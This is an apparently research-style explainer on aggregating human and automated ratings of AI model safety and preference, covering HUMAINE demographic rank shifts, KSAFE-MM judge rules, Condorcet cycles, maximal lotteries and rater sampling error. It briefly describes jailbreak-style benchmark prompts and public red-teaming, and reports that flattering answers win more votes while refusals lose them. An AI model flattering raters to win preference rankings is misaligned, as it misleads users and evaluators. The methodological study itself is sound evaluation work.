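The number ν sets how common ties are on that dimension. For example, a model could have an advantage of 0.3 on two dimensions, one where evenly matched models tie 10% of the time and one where they tie 65%.

| Tie rate for evenly matched models | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
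| 10% | 58% | 10% | 32% | 0.63 |
| 65% | 23% | 64% | 13% | 0.55 |

A win is worth one point and a tie half a point. On the dimension with many ties, the same advantage moves model A's score only about 40% as far from even. The models' scores are therefore closer together, and small errors can change their order more easily.

The adjustments are hierarchical, which means the fit estimates from all the data how large group differences usually are and pulls each adjustment towards zero accordingly. If a few dozen young voters happen to like one model, their votes barely change its estimated strength among young people. This reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a group preference, but it can also understate a real difference in a small group.

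Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Unrelated rankings would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so the groups mostly agreed.

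Part of each figure is due to chance, especially where the models' scores are close. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why the figure for age is about twice the others, because the groups had similar numbers of comparisons.

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among US participants aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, who ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. In the UK, Magistral Medium ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

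A model's rank also depended on what raters were asked to judge. Magistral Medium ranked second on interaction fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. Evaluators can't assume that a model raters like in general conversation will rank as high on safety, even when the raters are the same.

HUMAINE's statistical model adds up the effects of separate traits, just as the simple regression used for post-stratification does, so its group rankings leave out preferences found only in combinations of traits. Petrova and colleagues compared how often people in each combination of two traits declared a tie overall. In the US, combinations of age and politics explained 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups, beyond the separate effects of the two traits. In the UK, combinations of politics and ethnicity explained about 50%, though some of those groups were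 tiny, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with 26 observations. Tie rates measure indecision, not which model people chose, so they are only indirect evidence of what the additive rankings miss. HUMAINE also didn't stratify by gender, education or income.

All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* presents the company's access to a diverse pool of people as a strength of the leaderboard, so the company has a commercial interest in finding that the choice of raters matters. Petrova and colleagues released their votes, so others can check the analysis or recount the votes under another rule. PRISM also recruited through Prolific, so neither study includes people who would never sign up for paid online research.

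### Newer results from the leaderboard

Prolific still updates HUMAINE, and its data up to June 2026 covered 51 models and 23,707 people, according to *The State of HUMAINE*. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship, all from China, ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific attributes the split to US raters valuing substance more and UK raters valuing style more.

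The same report concludes that demographics explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. That figure comes from how much raters wrote in optional comments, so it doesn't directly measure which model they choose. A separate analysis found that demographics were almost unrelated to whether a rater's answers on the different dimensions agreed with their overall choice.

Small differences between groups of raters can still move a model several places in the rankings. Suppose a model wins 52% of its comparisons among US raters and 48% among UK raters, and the two groups are the same size. Nationality would explain only 0.16% of the variance in those votes. But if four other models had win rates between 49% and 51% in both countries, this model would rank above all four in the US and below all four in the UK.

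Prolific found larger differences between styles of judging. Some raters preferred one model on nearly every dimension, while others chose an overall winner even though they thought it was worse on some dimension. For the most frequently compared pairs of models, win rates differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. But Prolific inferred each rater's style from the same votes that the style was meant to explain, so evaluators can't yet use style to recruit a balanced pool. The finding is mainly a reason to look beyond demographics.

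By July 2026, the leaderboard had 54 models. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports on three new OpenAI models, which more than 2,000 people had tested within a day of their release. On average, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked 24th across the US groups and 27th across the UK groups, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 36th and 39th.

These three-place differences are within the uncertainty. Bhatia says about 1,100 comparisons per model are enough to put each model in a broad tier but not to determine its exact rank, and describes Terra's overall position as somewhere in the twenties.

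### Why did most safety comparisons end in a tie?

In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations may give participants too little to judge them on.

The conversation topics support the second explanation. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information and 10.5% as requests for personal advice. Sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts were among the most common subjects. Two models can both give good recipes even if only one of them would also explain how to make a nerve agent. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%. Bad health advice could do harm, but a participant might not recognise a dangerous error in advice that sounds confident.

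Some of the models compared in HUMAINE do score differently on tests with harmful requests. In the HELM Safety results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were 0.25 apart on HarmBench but only 0.04 apart on AnthropicRedTeam, so the size of the gap depends on which safety test is used.

Both explanations may be partly right, since the models could be equally safe in everyday conversation and differ under attack. HUMAINE could distinguish between the explanations by giving similar participants conversations about sensitive subjects, as Petrova and colleagues propose. If the tie rate stayed at 65%, the models would probably look alike to people even in conversations where safety mattered.

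In July 2026, models still differed far less on trust and ethics than on the other dimensions. Bhatia described most matchups on that dimension as close to a coin flip and advised readers not to put much weight on gaps in its ranking.

The votes that aren't ties may not be about safety either. The category combines reliability, transparency, ethics and safety, so one person may vote for a model that gives sources and another for one that refuses an offensive joke. Prolific also reports that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variance in the five answers, which suggests that people often form one general impression that influences every answer. A model could therefore gain votes for trust because it was pleasant to talk to.

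Some qualities that win votes, such as flattery and unjustified certainty, could make a model less safe. After accounting for how good each model was in general, Prolific estimated that an answer's odds of winning were 12% higher if it was one standard deviation more flattering. The odds were 9% lower if the answer's confidence matched the evidence better by one standard deviation. These estimates are rough because an AI judge scored both qualities.

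Refusals create a similar conflict. In PRISM, answers with a typical refusal phrase scored 9 points lower on the 100-point scale than other answers, after adjusting for features such as length and formatting. A model that refuses dangerous requests could therefore lose places in a preference ranking and gain them in a safety ranking. (It could also lose points for refusing harmless requests, which PRISM's figure doesn't separate out.)

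Kirk and colleagues also report that participants chose a non-refusing answer 73% of the time when at least one model refused. This is weaker evidence than the adjusted score, because choosing at random among four answers, one of them a refusal, would give 75%.

These conflicts also limit what we can infer about harm ratings from the group differences. Young Americans may have preferred Magistral Medium for its tone, without finding its answers less harmful than older people did. The 2.8-place shift across age groups is therefore not an estimate of how far a safety ranking would move.

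### Has anyone compared safety rankings across populations?

A brief search found no published figure for the rank correlation between different human populations' safety rankings of models. Several projects include many countries, several models or human ratings of harm, but the search found none that combines all three and has every population rate the same outputs.

The closest example among red-teaming exercises, in which people try to provoke bad outputs, took place in Asia in late 2024. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 350 people from nine countries tested four language models in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They looked for harmful stereotypes about social groups in their own countries.

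If the four models ranked differently in two of those countries, differences between the raters would be only one possible reason. Participants in different countries wrote different prompts, often in different languages, and a model may perform better in one language than another. The workshops before the exercise also identified each country's three main concerns about bias, so participants were looking for different kinds of bias.

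The raters' definition of harm may differ too. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting local people about the guidelines so that the threshold for "harmful" fits each country's expectations. This is a sensible way to find problems that matter locally, but it means that a comparison of rankings between countries changes both the raters and the standard.

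IMDA ran another challenge with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), it tested whether AI applications leak data, so it can't show whether countries agree about harmful content. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses the first Singapore exercise and two American ones. These exercises show that public red teaming can involve many people, which is different from having several populations judge the same outputs.

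*Pluralis v0.1* is more standardised. Its raters have lived in the place a response is meant for, and they follow written standards. India, for example, had 12 raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. They judged whether a response encouraged or enabled harm "within the legal and social context of the target locale", and separately whether it was culturally appropriate. But the people who rate the Tamil responses don't rate responses for other places, so a difference between two places could come from the responses, the local standard or the raters.

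The image study by Rastogi and colleagues comes closer in one respect, because people from 30 demographic groups rated the same images. However, it compared the groups' ratings and did not rank image generators. A similar dataset would allow a direct test of whether rankings differ between groups if it contained images from several generators for the same prompts and enough ratings from each group.

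Some researchers use AI judges to imitate groups of people. *Whose View of Safety?* made a separate judge for each of the 30 groups by telling a language model to rate images from the perspective of, for example, an Asian woman in Generation X. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of how safety evaluations of image generators handle culture, uses six judges, each adopting the perspective of a different world region. Each judge gave harms specific to its own region higher severity scores than the other five did on average. On the North American items, the North American judge averaged 7.5 and the others 6.2. The gap was smaller for South Asia, at 8.1 against 7.5.

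If people from these regions judged as the model judges did, each region would give the worst safety scores to generators that often produce content harmful in its own culture, so two regions could rank the same generators differently. The model judges may exaggerate such differences, however. In *CuRSE-Bench*, the Eastern judges rated harms specific to Western cultures about 0.2 points lower than a judge with no assigned culture did. Part of the gap between regions may therefore come from telling a model to take on a persona, and measuring how much would require ratings from people in those regions.

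## Do published model rankings differ between aggregation rules?

*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models under four aggregation rules. The choice of rule more than doubled the average harmfulness rate on one part of the test. The same models came first and last under every rule, but many in between changed places. The verdicts came from software, so this is only indirect evidence about human ratings.

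### Two automated judges and four rules

KSAFE-MM is a Korean safety benchmark for models that accept images as well as text. Its general part has 1,650 prompts about risks found in any country, such as weapons and privacy, most of them adapted from an English benchmark. Its Korean part has 12,485 prompts about local issues, such as the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands. Most of these use a "jailbreak", a disguise such as role play or a coding task meant to get past a model's safety training.

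Two language models, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, judged whether each response was harmful. For their main results, Kim and colleagues counted a response as harmful if either judge flagged it, which is the any-rater rule with two raters. They then recalculated the rates using each judge alone, and again requiring both to flag a response. The average rates across the 12 models were as follows.

| Rule | General part | Korean part |
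|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano alone | 33.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| Either judge flags the response | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| Both judges flag the response | 19.2% | 13.8% |

On the Korean part, the judges disagreed on 17.1% of responses (30.9 − 13.8), so more than half of the flagged responses were flagged by only one judge.

Kim and colleagues compared the ranking under each alternative rule with the either-judge ranking. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so if no two models tie, Kendall's tau also gives the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

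| Rule compared with "either judge" | General part: rho / tau | Pairs reversed | Korean part: rho / tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano alone | 0.99 / 0.94 | 2 | 0.92 / 0.79 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 0.69 / 0.52 | 16 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 5 |
| Both judges | 0.69 / 0.52 | 16 | 0.95 / 0.85 | 5 |

In the general part, two of the rules put 16 of the 66 pairs of models, about a quarter, in opposite order. Kim and colleagues call the ranking highly stable and conclude that the rule affects only the absolute rates, which is too strong for this part. Under every rule, A.X-4.0-VL-Light had the highest rate and GPT-5 nano had the lowest, so all 16 reversals are among the other ten models. For those ten, which make 45 pairs, tau between the two rules is only 0.29.

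The models with the highest and lowest scores kept their ranks because large gaps separated them from the others. Under the either-judge rule, A.X-4.0-VL-Light scored 61.6% on the general part, 17 points above the next model, and GPT-5 nano scored 13.3%, more than 15 points below the next-lowest model. The other ten models scored between 28.8% and 44.7%.

The average rates also help explain why one alternative rule barely changed the general ranking while the other two changed it a lot. GPT-5 nano flagged 13.9% of the general responses that Qwen3-235B passed, but Qwen3-235B flagged only 4.8% that GPT-5 nano passed. Dropping Qwen3-235B therefore removes few flags. Dropping GPT-5 nano, or requiring both to flag a response, removes many more. The reversals show that these flags were unevenly spread across the ranked models.

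Two models on the Korean part illustrate such an uneven shift. Phi-4-multimodal-instruct and the larger Ministral-3 were almost level under the either-judge rule, at 33.0% and 32.9%. With Qwen3-235B as the only judge, they scored 24.0% and 18.7%. Adding GPT-5 nano's flags thus raised Ministral-3's rate by about 14 points and Phi-4's by 9. (The refusal rates also differ slightly between the two sets of results, so they may not cover exactly the same responses.)

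A judge might favour models from its own family, which would distort any ranking that uses its scores. Three of the 12 models shared a family with one of the judges. When Kim and colleagues scored each of these models with only the unrelated judge, none moved more than two places.

### Would a large human pool behave the same way?

With only two judges, few rules are possible. Majority vote is the same as requiring both judges to flag an output, because more than half of two is two. A pool of 100 people allows many more cut-offs, and the rules' results can differ much more, partly because the any-rater rule flags more outputs as the pool grows.

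A larger pool could also make some rankings more stable. Under the mean rule, one unusual rater among 100 has little effect on a score, whereas replacing one of two automated judges can change half of the votes. The KSAFE-MM correlations could therefore be higher or lower than those from a large human pool.

Two automated judges also can't represent the range of human objections. If 30% of people object to a response for a reason that neither judge applies, no rule for combining the two verdicts will reflect their objection. The judges in KSAFE-MM did sometimes apply different standards. GPT-5 nano flagged a list of techniques for manipulating public opinion because it gave usable methods, while Qwen3-235B passed it as an educational explanation. Qwen3-235B flagged a comment mocking delivery workers' protests as condescending, but GPT-5 nano passed it because it contained no instructions.

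Those are two standards at most, and they depended on the wording of the task. Kim and colleagues found that the judge labelled a reply about manipulating photos unsafe when its instructions were in English but safe when they were in Korean. They used English instructions for the benchmark because they found the Korean verdicts too simplistic.

They also checked the automated verdicts against human labels on 300 responses and found 81.3% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63. This suggests the verdicts are reasonable on average, but not that people would rank the models in the same order.

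Human raters also disagreed about harm. Three Korean researchers who had not worked on the benchmark judged 110 of its items (prompts and images, not model responses). Pairs of raters agreed on 98.8% of judgements about cultural appropriateness but only 73.9% of judgements about harmfulness, with a kappa of 0.26 for harmfulness. All three came from one university department, so a more varied pool might well disagree more.

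A direct test would collect several human ratings of each model's outputs and recalculate the ranking under each aggregation rule. Bonagiri and colleagues did this for abuse ratings and got the same order from three methods, but they compared only two chatbots. With KSAFE-MM's 12 models, there are far more pairs whose order could change between rules.

### When majorities form a cycle

Harmfulness rates always rank models, apart from ties, because each model gets a number, but pairwise votes may not produce a ranking. Suppose three groups of raters compare three chatbots for safety, and each group cares most about a different kind of harm.

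| Group | Share of raters | Main concern | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Violence | A, B, C |
| 2 | 35% | Social bias | B, C, A |
| 3 | 25% | Medical advice | C, A, B |

Groups 1 and 3 consider A safer than B, so A beats B with 65% of the votes. Groups 1 and 2 consider B safer than C, so B beats C with 75%. Groups 2 and 3 consider C safer than A, so C beats A with 60%. The result is a loop called a Condorcet cycle, in which every chatbot loses to one of the others even though each rater has a consistent order.

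Bradley–Terry can't represent a cycle because it gives each chatbot a single strength. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. When the votes form a cycle, Bradley–Terry still finds the strengths that fit them best and produces an ordinary ranking from them.

If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the chatbots by their average share of wins. B wins 35% of its comparisons with A and 75% with C, an average of 55%. A averages 52.5% and C 42.5%. B therefore ranks first, and its fitted strength gives it about a 52% chance of beating A, although 65% of raters consider A safer.

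The order also depends on how often the evaluator compares each pair. If it compares A and C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, A's losses to C have little effect on the scores and Bradley–Terry ranks A first, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

Adding a copy of a chatbot can also change the order. Suppose a developer enters an exact copy of B, and all pairs again meet equally often. A wins 65% of its comparisons with each version of B and averages 56.7%. B wins 50% against its copy and averages 53.3%, so A overtakes it. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this sensitivity to copies as one reason to consider alternatives to Bradley–Terry in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. It matters for leaderboards because developers often release several closely related versions of a model.

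The PRISM ranking changed little when Kirk and colleagues switched to Elo ratings or average win rates. But those methods also return a single order, so comparing them won't necessarily reveal a cycle.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery avoids forcing the models into an order. It gives each model a probability, which an evaluator could read as the share of users who should get that model. The calculation has three steps:

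1. For each pair of models, calculate the margin: wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. In the chatbot example, A's margin over B is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.
2. For any candidate set of probabilities, calculate the average margin against each model as an opponent.
3. Choose the probabilities that make the worst of these average margins as good as possible.

There is always a lottery whose worst average margin is zero, so a model drawn from it wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If one model beats all the others, the lottery always selects it. If the top models beat each other in a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several models.

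For the three chatbots, the maximal lottery is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. Against A, the lottery draws A itself 50% of the time (an even contest), B 20% of the time (which wins 35%) and C 30% of the time (which wins 60%). Its win rate against A is therefore 25 + 7 + 18 = 50%, and the same calculation gives 50% against B and against C. B, which Bradley–Terry ranks first, has the smallest probability in the lottery.

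If a developer enters copies of B, the lottery divides B's 20% among them and leaves the probabilities of A and C unchanged. However, a small change in who votes can greatly change the probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of voters and three models. Among English-language voters, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each with 80% of the votes. Spanish-language voters agree except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Combining the groups in different proportions gives the following lotteries.

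| English share of the vote | Model 1's votes against model 3 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 51% | 50.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.4% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Between 51% and 49%, model 3 goes from no probability to nearly half, because one close contest changes hands and completes the cycle.

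### Making the lottery robust

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery to limit this sensitivity. The evaluator calculates a separate table of margins for each group of voters and decides how much of the total weight might shift between groups. The robust lottery is the one whose lowest margin, across every opponent and every permitted mix of groups, is highest.

If no weight can shift between groups, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. If all the weight can shift, the electorate could consist entirely of the group the lottery serves worst, so the rule picks the lottery that does best in that case.

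In the English and Spanish example, allowing any mix of the two groups produces a lottery that picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. The lottery's lowest win rate is 40%. Model 1 alone could have a win rate as low as 20%, which is its rate against model 3 among Spanish-language voters. Model 2 is a useful hedge because it beats model 3 in both groups, but an all-English electorate would be better off with model 1 alone.

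The method produces only a shortlist, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who needs a full ranking. It does allow extra conditions, such as a limit on average cost or a minimum score on another benchmark. A developer could, for example, require a minimum safety score while choosing models by general preference.

### What happens with real votes?

Khalaf and colleagues tried the method on votes cast between April and July 2025 on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. They kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes, about 71% of them on English prompts. Voters chose the answer they preferred in general rather than judging which was safer.

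With all the votes pooled, the maximal lottery assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. No other model beat it overall, so there was no cycle at the top of the ranking. Cycles may still exist lower down, but they do not affect the lottery once one model beats all the rest.

When the researchers allowed any mix of languages, the robust lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. In tests on the fifth of the votes left out of the calculation, allowing larger shifts in the language mix raised the win rate in the language group the lottery served worst and modestly lowered it in the groups it served best.

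The robust lottery also depended less on chance patterns in the votes. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on the held-back votes than on the votes used to calculate the lottery. The fully robust lottery's win rate dropped by about 2 points.

Khalaf and colleagues estimated how often two language groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, would disagree about which of two models was better. For the five most divided pairs of models, the rate was 42–47%. It was highest for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. English-language voters preferred Opus, while the Chinese, Polish and Russian groups preferred Flash.

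These reversal rates don't show that language groups disagree strongly. English prompts supplied 54 of the 86 votes on Flash and Opus, or 63%. If all the other groups lean the other way, the chance of drawing one group from each side is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47%, however large either side's majority is. The Chinese preference for Flash rests on five votes, and a 3–2 result would count as much as 5–0. These pairs were also the most divided of 253, some of which would look divided by chance.

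Even a real difference between languages may have causes other than the voters' tastes. The groups may ask about different topics, as they did in PRISM, or a model may write worse in some languages.

HUMAINE records voters' ethnicity and politics, so it allows a more direct comparison of groups of people. Khalaf and colleagues used its votes on 15 models and found a similar trade-off when they grouped voters by ethnicity. The robust lottery did better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served. The smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, only about 13 per pair of models, so its preferences between particular models are uncertain.

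### Choosing an automated grader

Evaluators who want software to judge harm usually choose a grader by testing how well it agrees with human labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) shows that the result of this test can depend on how evaluators collect and aggregate the labels.

Some items have more than one defensible rating. For example, a rater who sees only the words "Nice work, genius" may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, because the phrase could be praise or an insult. The rater must pick one answer in a forced-choice format, but selects every answer that could reasonably apply in a response-set format.

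Suppose 100 people rate such a comment. Twenty accept only "toxic", 40 accept only "not toxic", and 40 accept both. If ten of the people who accept both say "toxic" when they have to choose, the forced-choice result is 30 votes for "toxic" and 70 for "not toxic". An evaluator could summarise the ratings in four ways.

| Format | Aggregation rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Most common answer | Not toxic |
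| Forced choice | Share of raters choosing each answer | Toxic 30%, not toxic 70% |
| Response set | Every answer that at least half accept | Toxic and not toxic |
| Response set | Share of raters accepting each answer | Toxic 60%, not toxic 80% |

Twice as many people accept "toxic" as choose it. We can't tell this from the forced-choice votes, because they would be the same if 30 people accepted only "toxic" and 70 accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the instructions cover every case where several answers fit. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable would be enough.

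The missing information matters when an evaluator compares graders. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, everyone considers 10 toxic and 50 harmless. For the other 40, people accept both answers but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. Two graders match people on the 60 clear comments but differ on the other 40. Grader X accepts only "not toxic", while grader Y accepts both answers but chooses "toxic" when it has to pick one.

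| | Agreement on forced choices | Agreement on response sets | Comments for which "toxic" is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader X | 100% | 60% | 10 |
| Grader Y | 60% | 100% | 50 |
| People | | | 50 |

A forced-choice test selects X, but a moderator who wants to remove every comment that people could reasonably read as toxic needs Y, because X would miss 40 of the 50 comments. A moderator who wants to remove only unambiguously toxic comments could also use Y's response sets, by ignoring comments for which Y accepts both answers.

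Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as graders on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual accuracy and relevance. In the worst case, selecting a grader by its agreement with forced-choice ratings gave results 31% worse than selecting one by response sets.

On a task about toxic online comments, Mistral Small ranked first among graders by response sets but second to last under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, although it was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small.

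These results rank the graders, not the models whose outputs they grade. A poor choice of grader reverses the order of two models only if it affects their scores unequally. Suppose that 10% of model P's outputs are clearly toxic and the rest are harmless, while 5% of model Q's are clearly toxic and another 20% could be read as either toxic or harmless. Suppose also that an output counts as toxic whenever the grader accepts "toxic" as an answer. Grader X accepts it only for the clearly toxic outputs, so P scores 10%, Q scores 5%, and Q looks safer. Grader Y also accepts it for the ambiguous outputs, which raises Q's score to 25% and makes P look safer.

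In KSAFE-MM, the choice of judge changed the order of models. On its general part, the ranking from GPT-5 nano alone differed from the either-judge ranking on 2 of the 66 model pairs, and the ranking from Qwen3-235B alone differed from it on 16. The two single-judge rankings must therefore disagree on at least 14 pairs, so an evaluator using only one judge would order those pairs differently depending on which one they chose.

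## How can a real reversal be told from sampling noise?

Two panels of raters from the same population can put two models in opposite orders by chance. Suppose that model A's harmfulness rate in the whole population is 2 points below model B's, but the gap varies between raters. One rater's harmfulness rate may be 7 points lower for A than for B, and another's 3 points higher. If these gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points, a panel of five raters has about a 19% chance of ranking B as safer, even if it judges a very large number of outputs. Two such panels would put the models in opposite orders about 30% of the time, while two panels of 100 raters would almost never do so.

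A reversal between two rater pools is real if model A is safer according to one pool's population and model B is safer according to the other's. To show this, an evaluator needs a gap in each pool that is too large to be chance, and the two gaps must have opposite signs. A significant difference between the gaps isn't enough, because A could lead by 6 points in one pool and 1 point in the other, and the order would be the same.

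When two aggregation rules rank models differently using the same ratings, the reversal is certain for those ratings, but it might not happen again with new raters and new outputs.

### Three sources of error

Suppose that two models answer the same *N* prompts, and all *K* raters judge every reply as unsafe (1) or safe (0). For each rater and prompt, the evaluator subtracts the verdict on B's reply from the verdict on A's. Each result is the sum of four parts:

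result = true gap + rater's leaning + prompt's leaning + remainder

The rater's leaning is the difference between that person's average gap and the population's. The prompt's leaning is the same for a prompt: A may do unusually badly on questions about drugs, for example. The remainder covers everything else, such as careless mistakes or one person's objection to one reply. If the last three parts have standard deviations σ_R, σ_P and σ_E, the variance of the estimated gap under the mean rule is

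σ_R²/*K* + σ_P²/*N* + σ_E²/(*N* × *K*)

When a study averages over several conditions, only effects that change the comparison add to its error, and averaging over more conditions of one kind reduces only the effects that involve that kind. If a rater flags 10 percentage points more of each model's outputs, the gap between the models stays the same, so the rater's strictness adds no error to it. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies this general rule to AI ratings of patients.

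The prompt term also includes chance variation in the models' replies. Homan and colleagues point out that a model can reply differently to the same prompt because of random choices during generation and even the timing of parallel computations.

The table below gives the standard error of the gap (the square root of its variance), assuming invented standard deviations of 5 points for raters, 30 for prompts and 35 for the remainder.

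| Prompts | 5 raters | 20 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

With five raters, going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 barely reduces the standard error. The first term is 5²/5 whatever the number of prompts, so the standard error can't fall below 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. Adding prompts gives a more precise estimate of these five people's opinions, but no information about anyone else's. Likewise, with 100 prompts, the standard error stays at 3 points or more however many raters take part.

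A gap usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. With only five raters, the required multiple is higher, because five people give a poor estimate of how much raters vary. With unlimited prompts, the multiple is about 2.8, so the gap would typically have to exceed 6 points.

An evaluator with a complete rating table can estimate the spread between raters by calculating each rater's own gap. These gaps vary more than the raters' true leanings because each also contains noise from the limited number of prompts. With the invented figures and 100 prompts, the observed standard deviation would be about 6.1 points instead of 5, so the evaluator would have to subtract the excess variance.

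Raters can differ a lot in strictness but little in how they compare models. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a statistics tutorial, gives an example in which differences between participants' overall levels make up 29% of the random variance, while differences in how strongly the experimental condition affects each participant make up less than 0.1%. Harm ratings may behave differently, and DICES can't be used to check this because it includes only one chatbot.

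### What radiologists' studies can tell us

Radiology has long used this design to compare imaging methods. Every radiologist reads scans of every patient made with both methods, so the methods correspond to models, the patients to prompts and the radiologists to raters. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) starts from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta in 114 patients, using two kinds of MRI. The study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader gives a patient with a tear a higher rating than a patient without one.

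The two methods scored 0.941 and 0.897 on average, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0517). Hillis and Schartz then calculated how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. A study with six radiologists would need 170 patients and one with five would need 213, while one with three would not reach 80% even with 2,000 patients.

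A study needs far fewer patients if it treats its readers as fixed, which removes the rater term from the formula, but its conclusion then applies only to those readers. That may be what a company wants to know if the same five safety reviewers judge every release. If the company says that "people" find model A safer, it has to treat the five reviewers as a sample. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for such claims, preferably more, and complain that authors often don't state which populations their conclusions cover.

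### Resampling raters as well as outputs

The formula applies to the mean rule. Majority vote has no equally simple formula, because changing one vote may or may not change an output's label. Bootstrapping works for any rule. The evaluator builds a new dataset by drawing outputs at random from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the spread of the scores estimates the sampling error.

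A bootstrap that resamples only outputs leaves out the error from sampling raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita and colleagues compare three ways to resample both:

- The first draws items and raters separately and keeps each chosen rater's answers to all the chosen items. It needs a complete table, such as the one in DICES-350.
- The second draws items and then makes a fresh draw of raters for each item. A strict person may therefore count towards one item but not the next.
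- The third is for data collected in batches. It draws batches, then items within each batch, and then raters who judged that batch. The Stanford toxicity data have this structure, since the same raters judged 20 comments at a time.

The second scheme treats ratings as if a new group of people had judged every item, so raters' individual leanings average out across items. In the invented example with 1,000 prompts and five raters, this would give a standard error of about 1.1 points instead of the correct 2.5. A gap of 3 points would then look clearly significant even though it could easily be due to chance.

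Pandita and colleagues tested the schemes on a comparison whose right answer they knew. They resampled human ratings to create a reference set, then drew raters again for the same items to create an ideal "model A". They made model B the same way, but replaced a fixed share of its responses with random answers. A good test should show that A matches the reference set better than B.

The comparison was also run with A's and B's responses randomly mixed, which removes any real difference. The p-value reflects how often these mixed comparisons gave a larger gap than the real ones. The sampling was repeated 1,000 times for each combination of total ratings and raters per item.

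One measure was accuracy, the share of items on which a model's most common label matches the reference set's. Another was the mean absolute error between the shares of raters choosing each label. The table below gives the smallest number of ratings that produced a significant result, among totals from 100 to 50,000.

| Data and measure | Random answers in B | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
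|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | Not reached |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |

On DICES, with 5,000 ratings, tracking raters across items raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. The result is still significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but only narrowly. When only 20% of model B's answers were random, tracking had a larger effect, and accuracy never distinguished the models, even with 50,000 ratings.

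The fivefold increase for accuracy on the toxicity data is approximate. The researchers tried only certain totals, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Each entry also reflects the best number of raters per item, which an evaluator would not know in advance.

D3code, a set of potentially offensive texts rated in 21 countries, has results only under the second scheme. Those results do not account for each rater's leanings across items, so they are probably too optimistic.

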